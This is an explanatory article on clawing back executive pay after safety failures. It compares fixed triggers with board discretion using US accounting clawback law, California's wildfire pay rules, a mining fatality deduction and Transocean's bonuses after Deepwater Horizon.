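# Clawbacks of executive pay after safety failures: fixed triggers and board discretion

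## What a clawback is and who decides to use it

A clawback is a term in an executive's pay arrangements that requires the executive to return pay already received if a specified kind of failure later comes to light. It usually applies to variable pay (bonuses and share awards), not salary. Clawbacks spread through American companies after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs to repay bonuses when misconduct led to a restatement, a correction of financial statements the company had already published. Companies then wrote policies of their own. *Where are the Clawbacks?* (Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson, 2020) cites a count in which the share of S&P 1500 companies with a policy rose from 1 percent in 2000 to more than 60 percent in 2013.

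Most of those policies, like the Act, dealt with false accounts. A safety clawback lets a company recover pay over danger and physical harm, such as an explosion at a plant, deaths at a mine, or an AI system that causes serious damage. Whoever writes one has to choose whether a specified event forces the company to recover pay or the board decides whether to do so.

### From grant to sale

In an invented example, a chemicals company's compensation committee, the group of directors that sets executive pay, offers the chief executive a bonus of up to $1 million at the start of Year 1. The year goes well and she earns all of it. The committee pays her $500,000 in cash early in Year 2 and gives her the other $500,000 as restricted stock units (RSUs). Each unit is a promise of one share, which the company will deliver at the start of Year 5 if she still works there. Delaying pay in this way is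 called deferral. When the units vest at the start of Year 5, the shares become hers without further conditions, and she can sell them.

| Stage | What she holds | What can still reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | A chance of up to $1 million | Safety modifier |
| Years 2 to 4 | $500,000 in cash and $500,000 in unvested RSUs | Clawback for the cash, malus for the RSUs |
| Year 5, after vesting | The cash and the shares | Clawback |
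| After she sells the shares | Money, some of which she may have spent | Clawback |

A safety modifier is a term in the bonus formula that lowers the payout when safety results are poor. Guerdon Associates' *Are executive pay outcomes sufficiently impacted by fatalities?* (2025) examined Australia's hundred largest listed companies over two financial years and found nine that disclosed both deaths and a resulting change to executive pay. All nine cut annual bonuses, by between 10 and 30 percent and most often by 10. Some cuts came from a "gateway" in the formula, which reduces the safety part of the bonus if anyone dies, and boards made the others at their discretion.

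A modifier can reflect only what the committee knows when it settles the bonus, and some safety measures can do harm. According to SHRM's *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire*, the US workplace safety regulator would consider that a cash bonus for a month without recorded injuries might lead workers to stop reporting them. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2025), in *Safety in the Boardroom*, urge boards to focus on deaths and serious injuries instead of minor incidents.

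Malus and clawback apply after the committee has settled the bonus. Malus cancels or reduces pay that the company has awarded but has not yet vested. Clawback recovers pay that has vested or that the executive has already received. Together they are called pay recovery. The PRA (the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks) says in its October 2025 statement on pay that people often use "malus" and "clawback" interchangeably. American writers tend to call both "clawback".

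Malus is easier to apply than clawback because the company still has the money. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, reports a survey of its members in *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (2024). Only three jurisdictions described malus as highly challenging for firms to apply, while clawback was rated the hardest tool. Some labour laws give employers no right to reclaim wages already paid. Elsewhere, the company may need a court to settle the amount and the tax treatment, and the published cases have taken years. Firms at the FSB's workshop broadly agreed that clawback was overrated. *Why Executive Compensation Clawbacks Don't Work* (Bhagat and Elson, 2021) adds that recovery can become almost impossible once executives have cashed in their awards and left. Boards therefore commonly consider cutting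 the current year's bonus first, then malus, and clawback last.

### One accident under three policies

In Year 3 a reactor at one of the company's plants explodes and kills two workers. Investigators find that the plant put off replacing a relief valve in Year 1, after head office cut the maintenance budget with the chief executive's approval. She has $500,000 in cash from her Year 1 bonus and still holds the RSUs, which are worth another $500,000 if the share price has not moved.

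A fixed trigger is an event, defined in advance, that obliges the company to recover pay by a stated formula. Suppose that under the company's policy, if an explosion kills anyone at a company site, every executive officer loses 60 percent of the bonus for that year and for each of the two years before. The committee only has to establish that the explosion happened at a company site and killed someone, then calculate 60 percent of each bonus. It does not consider the valve. For Year 1 the chief executive owes $600,000, so the committee cancels her RSUs and claims $100,000 of the cash. The finance chief, who had no part in maintenance, loses the same percentage. Even a fixed rule can leave the board some choice about how to recover the money. Center On Executive Compensation's *SEC Agrees to Board Discretion on Method of Recoupment* notes that boards applying the US accounting rule may cancel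 unvested awards instead of asking for a cheque.

Under discretionary recovery, the board decides whether to act, against whom and for how much. WorldatWork, an association for pay professionals, recommends that most companies have such a policy, which it describes as granting "the ability, but not the obligation" to recover. NASPP, an association for people who run employee share plans, points out that discretion can enter twice, first over whether the event meets the terms of the policy and then over whether to enforce it. The invented company's policy might allow recovery from any executive whose conduct contributed to serious harm. The committee would hire outside lawyers, read the investigators' findings and hear the chief executive's account. The policy would then allow it to cancel all of the operations chief's RSUs and a third of the chief executive's, and take nothing from the finance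 chief. It would also allow the committee to decide that approving a budget does not count as contributing to harm, or that it does count but the company needs to keep her during the rebuilding.

A mandatory review requires the board to consider recovery after a defined event but leaves some or all of the outcome to its judgment. Here the two deaths would start the review whether or not the directors wanted one. The policy might require the committee to freeze the chief executive's RSUs, obtain a report on the causes within six months, and record a decision with reasons, but the committee could still decide to take nothing. Similarly, the PRA, which supervises British banks, expects them to set out in advance the kinds of case that may lead to a cut, while their pay committees keep full discretion to add further criteria.

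### The six parts of a policy

All three policies have to settle the same six matters.

1. The event. Debevoise's *Rethinking Clawback Policies for the 2025 Compensation Season* (2024) gives the usual triggers in discretionary policies, among them fraud, breaches of law or of the company's code, and misconduct that damages its finances or reputation. Apart from inaccurate accounts, everything on the law firm's list is a kind of misconduct. A chief executive who approves a maintenance cut may have committed none, so a safety policy needs an event of its own, such as a death or a chemical release above a stated quantity.
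2. The people covered. The PRA expects banks to consider more than the direct culprits. Its list takes in staff who should have known of a failure and did too little about it, and senior people whose role makes them answerable for it.
3. The pay covered. A policy limited to pay with performance targets leaves out time-vested equity, meaning shares or options that an executive earns simply by staying.
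4. The look-back period, which is the span of past pay that the company can recover. National Law Review's *UK PRA Clawbacks* compares two early proposals: the American one covered the three fiscal years before a restatement, and the British one up to seven years from the grant of the award.
5. The decision-maker, usually the compensation committee. Guidance on misconduct from the FSB (2018) asks firms to make clear who may use discretion and what limits it.
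6. The disclosure. The UK's corporate governance code, which Bvalco's *2024 UK Corporate Governance Code* quotes, asks companies to specify the circumstances in which they could recover pay and to describe the provisions in the annual report. Many do this only in part. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) summarises a review of 100 companies by the Financial Reporting Council, the code's keeper, in which 84 percent disclosed the circumstances. Deloitte's *Corporate reporting insights 2026* found that some companies did not report whether they had used the provisions in the past year.

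### Why safety is harder than accounting

Clawbacks are easiest to apply to accounting errors. *SEC Adopts Rules for Mandatory Clawback Policies* (White, Hilfers and colleagues, 2022) summarises Rule 10D-1, the American rule that requires listed companies to recover incentive pay that executives received because of wrongly reported figures. If a formula paid an executive $1 million on the reported profit and would have paid $700,000 on the corrected profit, she owes $300,000. Nobody has to prove that she did anything wrong. Fried (2016) calls this a no-fault excess-pay clawback.

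After the explosion there is no overstated profit to subtract, because the Year 1 profit was real. Suppose that putting off the valve and similar work saved $2 million in a year when the company earned $400 million. If the bonus rose in proportion to profit, the saving was worth about $5,000 to the chief executive. Nobody would think $5,000 a serious response to two deaths, so a larger sum needs another justification, either as a penalty or as a judgment of what the year's work was worth given the danger it created. It is hard to justify any particular figure on either basis. In the Australian sample, the company with five deaths cut its bonuses by 10 percent, the same as companies with one death. Guerdon Associates conclude from their figures that boards need some discretion over the amount, though boards in the sample were already using it.

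Responsibility is also harder to assign. The chief executive approved the budget, the plant manager chose which valve work to postpone, and an earlier operations chief may have let the plant run down for a decade. Bank regulators described much the same difficulty to the FSB, saying that the amount to recover is hard to estimate because a firm's results depend on many things outside any one person's responsibility. Where a failure is collective, the PRA lets banks cut the bonus pool of a business unit or of the whole firm. This avoids apportioning blame, but it also reduces the bonuses of people who were not at fault.

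The delay before a failure also affects which remedies are available. The valve held for two years, but it might have held for eight, and by then the chief executive could have sold her shares and retired. The PRA warns banks that failures can take years to come to light, and tells them that they may reduce any variable pay the person still has at risk, even if it relates to a different year. This works well while the person is still collecting awards, but a clawback is the only option once they have left with everything vested.

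### The basic dispute

The argument for a fixed trigger starts with directors' reasons not to recover pay. They appointed the chief executive and work with her, and recovering her pay may look like an admission of fault while victims' families are suing. When American regulators proposed their accounting rule, The Race to the Bottom's *Clawbacks, Fiduciary Duties, and Block-Tagging (Part 2)* argued that state law put directors under no meaningful duty to seek recovery and that a board could easily justify declining to. The FSB recounts, for example, that the pay committee at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, knew of weaknesses in risk management but left executives' variable pay alone because it feared more of them would leave.

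Discretionary clawback policies are common, but companies rarely recover pay. Daily Journal (2025) cites a count in which 70 percent of S&P 500 companies had policies wider than the stock exchanges require. Christensen and colleagues examined 6,736 restatements from 2004 to 2019, of which 500 involved alleged misconduct, and could match only 15 to a recovery that the company itself had begun. They suggest that companies may be deterred by the cost of litigation, the difficulty of the calculation or fear of putting off future recruits, or may have adopted their policies for show. The study also found some evidence that boards dismiss executives instead of recovering their pay. These are accounting cases, and many of the restatements may have called for no repayment, but 15 is still small compared with the 500 that involved alleged misconduct. In the British review that Macfarlanes summarise,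 all but one of the companies had malus and clawback provisions and only one reported using them. That review is weaker evidence because it covers a single year, in which most of the companies presumably had nothing to recover for.

Critics object that fixed triggers ignore the circumstances of each case. Peirce (2022), who voted on the American rule as a commissioner, complained that it could force companies to pursue trivial sums, and National Law Review notes that the rule allows no discretion even for an employee who had nothing to do with the problem. Fixed triggers could produce worse results in safety cases. If the same valve had failed on a Sunday, when the plant was empty, nobody would have died and the executives would have kept everything despite the same neglect. They would have lost 60 percent even if a saboteur had caused the explosion.

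Fixed triggers have also produced few recoveries so far. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2025), a November post on a blog for pay advisers, reports that very few companies had yet had a restatement that led to recovery under the mandatory rule. Directors' timidity therefore cannot fully explain why recoveries are rare when boards have discretion. A power that boards seldom use might still make executives more careful, but the studies of deterrence mostly concern accounting. If a board with discretion recovers nothing and does not publish its reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no grounds for recovery or never considered the case.

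## The accounting clawback that US law requires

US law has two clawbacks for false accounts. The first is section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The second is section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, put section 954 into effect through Rule 10D-1. Because of that rule, almost every company listed on a US exchange now has a fixed trigger in its pay arrangements, though only for accounting errors.

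### Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 304 applies only to the chief executive and chief financial officer, and only after a restatement that results from misconduct. Under OpenJurist's *15 USC 7243*, they must reimburse the company for any bonus, incentive pay or equity pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published or filed the faulty accounts. They must also hand over any profit they made by selling the company's securities in those months.

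The section does not specify whose misconduct counts. In *SEC v. Baker* (2012), according to a commentary on vLex, a federal court in Texas agreed with the SEC that the two officers must repay even if they did nothing wrong. A federal appeals court reached the same result in *SEC v. Jensen* in 2016. A finance chief can therefore have to repay a year's bonus because of a fraud by sales staff that she knew nothing about. She must repay all of it, however little the false figures added to it.

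The money goes back to the company, but only the SEC can bring the claim. Appeals courts have rejected shareholders' attempts to sue under section 304 on their companies' behalf, for example in *In re Digimarc* (2008). The SEC may also exempt anyone it thinks fit, under the closing words of the section in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018). The duty to repay is therefore strict as written, but its enforcement depends on the SEC's decision to pursue the case. OpenJurist's *15 U.S.C. § 7243* counts 35 court decisions that have applied the section. That is a poor measure of how often executives have repaid money, since it presumably misses many settlements and includes suits that shareholders lost.

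### How Rule 10D-1 works

The Dodd-Frank Act removed both the regulator's and the board's discretion over whether to recover pay. According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Long-Awaited Final Clawback Rule* (2022), Congress told the SEC in 2010 to make stock exchanges require listed companies to have a recovery policy. The SEC proposed a rule in 2015, left it on its long-term agenda for years, and adopted it in October 2022 by three votes to two. According to PwC's copy of the rule, an exchange must refuse or end the listing of any company that does not comply. Companies had until 1 December 2023 to adopt their policies.

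Either of two kinds of restatement triggers the clawback, and nobody has to show misconduct. In a "Big R" restatement, the company withdraws and reissues its old accounts because they contained an error serious enough to mislead readers. In a "little r" restatement, the company revises the old figures in its next report because the error, though minor in each earlier year, would distort the current year if the company left it alone or corrected it all at once. SEC staff estimated that little r restatements might be roughly three times as common as Big R ones, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks* (2022). The two commissioners who voted against the rule thought it too broad and too prescriptive.

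Once a restatement is due, the company must review the pay of all its executive officers, past and present. They include the president, the finance chief, the chief accountant, the heads of the main business units and anyone else who makes policy for the company. The review covers the three completed fiscal years before the date the company had to restate. If directors of a calendar-year company conclude in March 2027 that its accounts are wrong, the policy covers pay for 2024, 2025 and 2026. Directors cannot exclude an earlier year's pay by delaying that conclusion, because the rule uses the date they reasonably should have reached it, if that is sooner. A bonus counts as pay for the year in which the executive met the target, even if the company pays it later.

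The amount comes from a subtraction:

Amount owed = pay received − pay due on the restated figures

Suppose a bonus plan pays the chief executive $2.0 million if annual profit reaches $500 million, and $1.4 million if it reaches only $450 million. The company reports $500 million and pays her $2.0 million. It later discovers that it recorded $50 million of profit too early. On the corrected profit of $450 million, she would have received $1.4 million, so she owes the company $0.6 million.

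That figure is before tax. If she paid tax at 40 percent, she kept $360,000 of the excess, but she still owes the company $600,000 and has to seek any tax relief herself. If an award depended on the share price, the company cannot recalculate it directly, because nobody knows exactly what the price would have been if the accounts had been correct. It must make a reasonable estimate, keep a record of how it did so and give that record to the exchange.

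The amount recovered depends on how the bonus plan is structured and can have little to do with how serious the error was. Under the same plan, a company that reported a profit of $540 million and restated it to $510 million would recover nothing, because the restated profit was still above the $500 million target. A company that restated its profit from $500 million to $499 million would recover $0.6 million for a $1 million error.

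### Exceptions and indemnity

A company can leave money uncollected only if its independent directors find recovery impracticable on one of three grounds:

- The company would have to pay outsiders, such as lawyers, more than it stands to recover. It must first make a reasonable attempt to collect and keep a record of it.
- Recovery would break a law of the company's home country that was already in place on 28 November 2022, and a lawyer there has confirmed this.
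- Recovery would probably cost a broad employee retirement plan its tax status.

The board cannot waive recovery because the executive was innocent or because it wants to keep her. The rule sets no minimum amount, although the first ground will allow the board to waive some small claims.

The company also may not protect its executives from the loss by repaying them or by paying the premiums on insurance against recovery, though executives may buy a policy with their own money. Without this ban, a board could recover $0.6 million and then give it back. The ban is harder to enforce when a compensation committee makes up the loss with a generous salary the following year.

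Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it adopted the rule, defended it by arguing that executives were never entitled to the money. This explains why the rule requires no finding of fault and recovers much less than section 304. Suppose misconduct caused the $50 million error. In the 12 months after the company filed the false accounts, the chief executive received her bonus, $3.0 million of her time-based shares vested, and she made $1.0 million by selling shares she already owned.

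| What she received | Owed under section 304 | Owed under Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.0 million bonus tied to profit | $2.0 million | $0.6 million |
| $3.0 million of time-vested shares | $3.0 million | Nothing |
| $1.0 million profit on older shares | $1.0 million | Nothing |
| Total | $6.0 million | $0.6 million |

Anything she repays under section 304 counts toward what she owes under Rule 10D-1. If the error was an honest mistake, she owes nothing under section 304, which works as a penalty for presiding over misconduct, but she owes the same amount under Rule 10D-1 because that rule corrects an overpayment.

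### Disclosure and results

The SEC (2022) requires each listed company, including those that develop AI, to file its recovery policy as an exhibit to its annual report. The report's cover has two check boxes. The company ticks the first if the accounts in the report correct an error in earlier accounts, and the second if the correction was a restatement that required it to work out whether executives had to return any pay.

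If executives owe money after a restatement, the company must report the date of the restatement, the total owed, how it calculated that total and how much remains unpaid at the end of the year. Among the top executives whose pay it already reports individually, it must name anyone who has owed money for 180 days or more and anyone from whom it has decided not to collect. If the company concludes that nobody owed anything, it must briefly explain why, so investors can see whether the board checked.

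Even so, nobody seems to have published a full count of recoveries since 2023. Recoveries appear to have been few so far, although Christensen and colleagues' sample averages about 420 restatements a year. Recoveries are few partly because the policies had to cover only pay that executives received from 2 October 2023 onward, so a restatement in 2024 could reach little of that pay. Some companies will also have restated figures that did not affect anyone's bonus, or that stayed above the target, as in the example above. Companies could therefore be obeying the rule even though recoveries are few.

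### What the SEC proposes to change

The SEC is now reconsidering its disclosure requirements for executive pay. Critics at a June 2025 SEC meeting complained that the clawback rules and other Dodd-Frank requirements took significant resources, especially at smaller companies, without necessarily giving investors useful information, according to EIN Presswire's *Insights from the SEC Roundtable on Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2025). Some investors there wanted more disclosure.

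On 13 November 2026 the SEC largely sided with the companies in a proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026). The proposal would remove the check boxes and the data tags that let a computer find and read clawback disclosures, as Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026) explains. Companies would also have to report individual pay only for the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of the usual five or so people. Greenberg Traurig notes that this would affect clawback disclosure. Presumably a company would no longer have to name a division head who had failed to repay.

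The SEC's proposal would not change the duty to recover pay, and only Congress could repeal section 954. Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) reports that the SEC wants to drop disclosures that, in its view, section 954 does not require. The SEC estimates that the whole package would save the average company about $244,000 a year, but removing the check boxes can account for very little of that. Companies would still have to work out what executives owe after every restatement, which is the expensive part. Without the check boxes, anyone who wanted to count recoveries would have to search through thousands of annual reports instead of filtering them by a ticked box.

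An earlier proposal, from May 2026, would exempt about 81 percent of public companies from several pay disclosures and from shareholders' advisory vote on executive pay. Shareholders in those companies would lose a regular chance to object to how the board handled pay, including any clawbacks.

Neither proposal had taken effect by the end of November 2026, so the current disclosure rules still applied. Comments on the November proposal are due by 19 January 2027. If the SEC adopts it during 2027, calendar-year companies could use the new rules in 2028 and would have to use them in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

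### Why a safety failure recovers nothing

The valve failure at the invented chemicals company will lead to bills for repairs, compensation and perhaps fines, but the company will record them in Year 3 or later. Its Year 1 profit of $400 million stands. Accountants correct old accounts only for errors, such as bad arithmetic, a misapplied accounting standard or facts that the company had at the time and ignored. The company did not owe anyone money for the worn valve in Year 1, so leaving it out of the accounts was not an error.

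Rule 10D-1 does not apply without a restatement. The chief executive would keep her whole bonus even if an engineer had warned her in writing that the valve might kill someone. If the shares lost a third of their value after the explosion, she would still keep an award she had earned on the old share price. Section 304 covers misconduct, but only when it results in a restatement, so it would not apply even if plant managers had forged the valve's inspection records.

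Safety failures sometimes involve false accounts. Suppose the company had also hidden a $20 million injury claim from an earlier accident, which it expected to lose. Correcting the accounts would cut Year 1 profit by 5 percent. If the chief executive's $1 million bonus was proportional to profit, she would owe $50,000. She would owe the same amount if the company had hidden a $20 million bill for office furniture, because the formula depends only on the size of the accounting error.

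The rule also does not cover bonuses based on false safety figures. A company might base a fifth of the bonus on its injury rate and later discover that managers had left dozens of injuries out of the records. It could recalculate the bonus as easily as it could after correcting a profit figure, but the rule does not require it to recover the difference, because an injury rate is not a financial measure and correcting it is not a restatement. The company could commit to recovering the difference in its own policy.

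### Time-vested equity

Rule 10D-1 applies only to pay that an executive is granted, earns or vests in at least partly by meeting a financial reporting measure. These measures include profit, revenue and anything else derived from the accounts, as well as share price and total shareholder return. The rule does not cover salary, bonuses awarded entirely at the board's discretion, or awards for meeting an operational goal such as finishing a new plant.

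Time-vested equity falls outside the definition because the executive earns it by staying employed. If a company grants its chief executive 30,000 RSUs that vest after three years of service, she would have received the same 30,000 on the corrected accounts, so the company recovers nothing, even if false profits pushed up the share price and she sold at its peak. Under section 304 she could lose both the shares and the profit, but only if there was misconduct and the SEC pursued her.

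Whether the rule covers an award depends on how the executive earned it, whatever the award is called. The chemicals company paid half of its chief executive's bonus in RSUs. If she earned that bonus by meeting a profit target, the rule covers those RSUs even though they now vest over time. It would not cover RSUs that the company gave her for joining.

The rule's effect on an executive therefore depends on how the company pays her. If she receives a $1 million profit-linked bonus and $9 million in time-vested shares, a restatement puts a tenth of her variable pay at risk. A board can reduce that fraction by moving pay from the bonus into time-vested shares. If it copies the rule's definition of pay into a safety clawback, it also won't be able to use that clawback to recover the $9 million after an explosion.

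## Writing a fixed trigger for a safety failure

Under Rule 10D-1, the company's accounts supply both the trigger and the amount to recover. An explosion or a fire produces no such figure, so a company that wants a fixed trigger for safety has to decide in advance which event counts, who certifies that it happened, how severe it must be, whether fault matters, and what share of pay the executives lose.

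### Which event counts

A fixed trigger can be tied to a harm, a regulator's finding or a breach of a required procedure, and the choice determines how soon it applies. At the invented chemicals company, the plant put off replacing a relief valve in Year 1, and the explosion killed two workers in Year 3. A trigger tied to the deaths would have applied only in Year 3, while one tied to a breach could have applied in Year 1 if the delay broke a required procedure.

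| Trigger | Example | When it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | An explosion at a company site kills someone | Year 3, on the day | Depends partly on luck |
| Regulator's finding | The safety regulator rules that the company broke the law | Perhaps Year 5, after any appeal | Slow, and a settlement may avoid it |
| Breach of procedure | A safety valve stays in service 90 days past its replacement date | Year 1 | The company writes the procedures |

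A harm trigger is the easiest to apply, because outsiders can check whether someone died. But deaths are rare enough that chance has a large effect on whether executives lose pay in a given year. Suppose deaths at a company occur independently and average one every two years, and any death triggers a clawback. The executives will lose pay in about 39 percent of years. If they let standards slip until the average number of deaths doubles, they will still keep all their pay in about 37 percent of years.

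If the trigger is a regulator's finding, the directors don't have to judge a chief executive they appointed, and the regulator can compel evidence. However, the finding may take years, and linking pay to it gives executives a personal reason to contest it with the company's money. They might also have the company accept a large fine in a settlement that avoids any finding, so the clause has to cover settlements.

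A procedural trigger applies to the decision to leave the valve in place, whether or not the valve ever fails. That decision is what executives control most directly. But they also control the procedures, and could avoid the trigger by lengthening the valve's replacement interval from five years to eight. A company can reduce this problem by using procedures that a regulator has approved, though it then has to decide which breaches are serious enough to cost someone a bonus.

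### California's fatal-wildfire clause

California's electricity law includes a harm trigger, but only as an option. *Public Utilities Code section 8389*, added by the California Legislature's *AB 1054*, passed in 2019, requires a utility that wants a yearly safety certificate to have a pay structure for its executive officers that a state office has approved. The structure must make safety a priority and use performance measures that are "measurable and enforceable". It "may include tying 100 percent of incentive compensation to safety performance". It may also deny executives "all incentive compensation" if the utility causes a "catastrophic wildfire" that kills at least one person.

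The word "may" allows a utility to obtain approval without adopting the denial. The section also does not define "catastrophic" or appoint anyone to decide whether the utility caused the fire. Guidance from the Wildfire Safety Division (2020), which approved the pay structures at the time, cites the clause as 8389(e)(4), but it is now 8389(a)(4).

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety) now does this work. It has approved pay structures for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, San Diego Gas & Electric and the small utility Bear Valley, but it does not set or approve salaries. Energy Safety's *Executive Compensation* shows that the state rejected Bear Valley's plan in April 2021 and approved a revised one that August.

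Executive bonuses can rise under an approved pay structure even when safety worsens. In 2024, Southern California Edison's equipment started 178 fires, up from 90 the year before, and five contractors died working on its system. Cash bonuses for four of the top five executives still rose, by as much as 17 percent, according to a Los Angeles Times article reproduced by The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group. Their share awards, which were worth far more, did not depend on safety. The group has repeatedly asked regulators to reject the company's plans, arguing that its pay committee has "undue discretion" in setting goals and deciding whether executives have met them. The full denial clause applies only to deaths in wildfires, so it would not have covered contractors killed in ordinary electrical work.

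The Eaton fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles in January 2025 and damaged or destroyed more than 10,000 structures, according to Bloomberg's *Edison Slashing Top Executive Bonuses After Deadly LA Fire* (2026). The utility and its parent, Edison International, cut three top executives' annual bonuses for 2025 by about 40 percent and some other executives' by about 20 percent. Edison International's *Edison Proxy Statement* describes this as a decision by the pay committees, which "was not a reflection on the performance" of the company or the individuals. Evidently no rule had automatically cancelled the bonuses, at least while the cause of the fire was in dispute.

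In August 2026 California lawmakers proposed a mandatory rule in Senate Bill 492, which would have barred bonuses for senior executives if their utility started a fire that damaged or destroyed 500 or more structures (Good and Hering, *California utility stocks slide on wildfire legislation*, 2026). The Assembly declined to vote on the bill, and it died on 1 September (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers kill wildfire bill after utility complaints*, 2026). The main dispute was over who should pay for wildfire damage, so the bill's failure is poor evidence of how lawmakers felt about the bonus ban. A California Senate committee paper lists a milder option, a legal minimum for how much utility executives' pay must depend on safety.

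### Certification, severity, fault and amount

The Eaton fire also shows why a policy has to specify who certifies the cause of a failure. When Edison announced the cuts in February 2026, it conceded only that its equipment might have started the fire, as Insurance Journal's *Edison Is Slashing Top Executive Bonuses After Deadly LA Fire* (2026) reported. By September, the Los Angeles Times had reported that investigators had found Edison's equipment responsible. A trigger that required an official finding of cause would not yet have been met when the committees settled the bonuses, 13 months after the fire. The policy would have had to let the company hold back the bonuses until the finding, or recover them afterwards. Directors could act sooner if they certified the cause themselves, but they would regain much of the discretion that a fixed trigger is supposed to remove.

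The choice of what to count matters as much as the threshold. Section 8389 refers to deaths, and Senate Bill 492 reportedly counted buildings. A fire that killed three people and burned 40 houses might meet only the first test, while one that burned 600 evacuated houses would meet only the second. Press accounts of the bill disagreed about its trigger. AP's *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms* put the threshold at more than 500 buildings, and Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers strike wildfire deal* (2026) described a ban on bonuses in years when a company causes a fatal fire. A pay policy with the same ambiguity would invite a lawsuit after the first serious fire. The drafter could avoid choosing between the tests by requiring recovery when a fire meets either one, but this would trigger recovery more often.

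California already makes utilities pay for damage from fires their equipment ignites, even if no judge finds them negligent. A no-fault pay trigger would treat executives the same way. It would be quick to apply because nobody would have to establish who knew what about a particular power line. A short list of exclusions, such as sabotage by an outsider, would prevent the most obvious injustices, and the executive would still have to prove that an exclusion applied. Each exclusion gives the executive's lawyers something to argue about, so a long list would turn the fixed trigger into a case-by-case inquiry.

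The last choice is how much pay to take, and from which awards. According to T&D World's *California Compromise on Wildfire Reform Leaves PG&E, Edison More Exposed*, Senate Bill 492 covered only short-term bonuses, so an executive paid mostly in shares would have kept most of her variable pay. Section 8389's phrase "all incentive compensation" is broader and could include shares.

Taking all of a year's incentive pay after the first event leaves executives with none of it to lose after a second. If the Eaton fire, which started in January, had triggered such a rule, a second fire in July would have cost them no more of that year's incentive pay. A company could extend the loss from a second event to earlier years' pay. It could also take only 60 percent for the first event and keep the rest at risk, but the smaller penalty may be hard to defend after 19 deaths.

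### A fatality deduction at a mine

Where deaths recur, as they can in mining, a company may write a deduction for fatalities into its annual bonus. The deduction is a safety modifier, not a clawback, but the company must make the same choices about severity and amount. Some companies in Guerdon Associates' Australian sample used one form of it, a gateway.

A hypothetical mining company sets its chief executive a target bonus of $2 million, with 20 percent based on safety and 80 percent on profit and production. She scores 110 percent of target on safety and 120 percent on profit and production, so her bonus before any deduction is 118 percent of target, or $2.36 million.

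| Deaths in the year | Gateway: safety part falls to zero | Deduction: 10 percent of the bonus per death |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.36 million | $2.36 million |
| One | $1.92 million | $2.12 million |
| Three | $1.92 million | $1.65 million |

The gateway costs her $440,000 however many people die. The other rule deducts more with each death, but after one death it still leaves her with more than her target bonus, because high production offsets the deduction. The company could prevent this by also capping the bonus at a fraction of target after any death. The company would also have to defend that rule's deduction, which is in effect a price of $236,000 per death. That may explain the appeal of a gateway. But after one death, a gateway gives executives no further financial reason to prevent a second that year.

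### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its next statement to shareholders, the company said that, by its own two measures, 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history". SEC staff asked for the basis of that claim, and Transocean (2011) set out the bonus formula in its reply.

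A quarter of each executive's target bonus depended on safety, split equally between two measures. The first was the number of recordable incidents per 200,000 hours worked. A recordable incident is any work injury or illness that needs more than minor first aid, so a death counted the same as a cut that needed stitches. The second was a severity rate. The managers responsible for a rig scored each incident for the harm it could have caused, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The company reviewed the scores, added them up and divided the total by hours worked.

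The safety bonus paid more for lower incident and severity rates. In 2010, the year of the explosion, the incident rate was 0.74 against a target of 0.73, which earned 95.2 percent of the target payout for that measure. The severity rate was 35.4 against a target of 38.0, which earned 134.8 percent. The combined safety payout was 115 percent of target.

The deaths had little effect because the formula spread them over 40.4 million hours of work across the whole fleet. The severity scores for the year totaled 7,133. If Transocean scored each of the nine employee deaths separately, the deaths contributed 270 points, less than 4 percent of the total. They also added nine recordable incidents to roughly 140 others. On those assumptions, the nine deaths reduced the bonus by only 5 or 6 percent of its target.

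The compensation committee then intervened on the chief executive's recommendation, paying nothing for the incident rate but leaving the severity payout in place.

| Measure | Weight | Formula result, in percent of target bonus | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable incident rate | 12.5 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Potential severity rate | 12.5 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Cash flow | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Building new rigs | 10 | 0 | 0 |
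| New business software | 15 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Total | 100 | 56.7 | 44.8 |

The software figure is the one needed to reach the company's total. The score reported in the filing for that measure would produce about 26, but the filing's scale for the measure gives 28.

Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) reported bonuses of $898,282 for five executives. Safety accounted for nearly 38 percent of that, or about $340,000, because the executives earned nothing for cash flow or new rigs. The article described a quarter of the bonuses as tied to safety, but that was safety's weight in the plan.

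The SEC staff later pressed for the history of deaths as well, and Transocean (2011) agreed in November to revise its disclosure. In the figures it gave the SEC, the injury rate fell as deaths rose.

| Year | Employee deaths | Recordable incident rate | Committee's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | 0.86 | No payout for safety |
| 2009 | 4 | 0.77 | No bonus at all |
| 2010 | 9 | 0.74 | No payout for half of the safety part |

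The formula produced a bad result, and the committee's discretion corrected only part of it. In 2009 the committee cancelled whole bonuses to stress the company's commitment to safety, but a year later it was more lenient after more than twice as many deaths. A rule that any death cancels the safety part of the bonus would have removed the remaining 16.9 percent of target without discussion, though the executives would still have been paid for installing software.

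### How fixed triggers fail, and what the remedies cost

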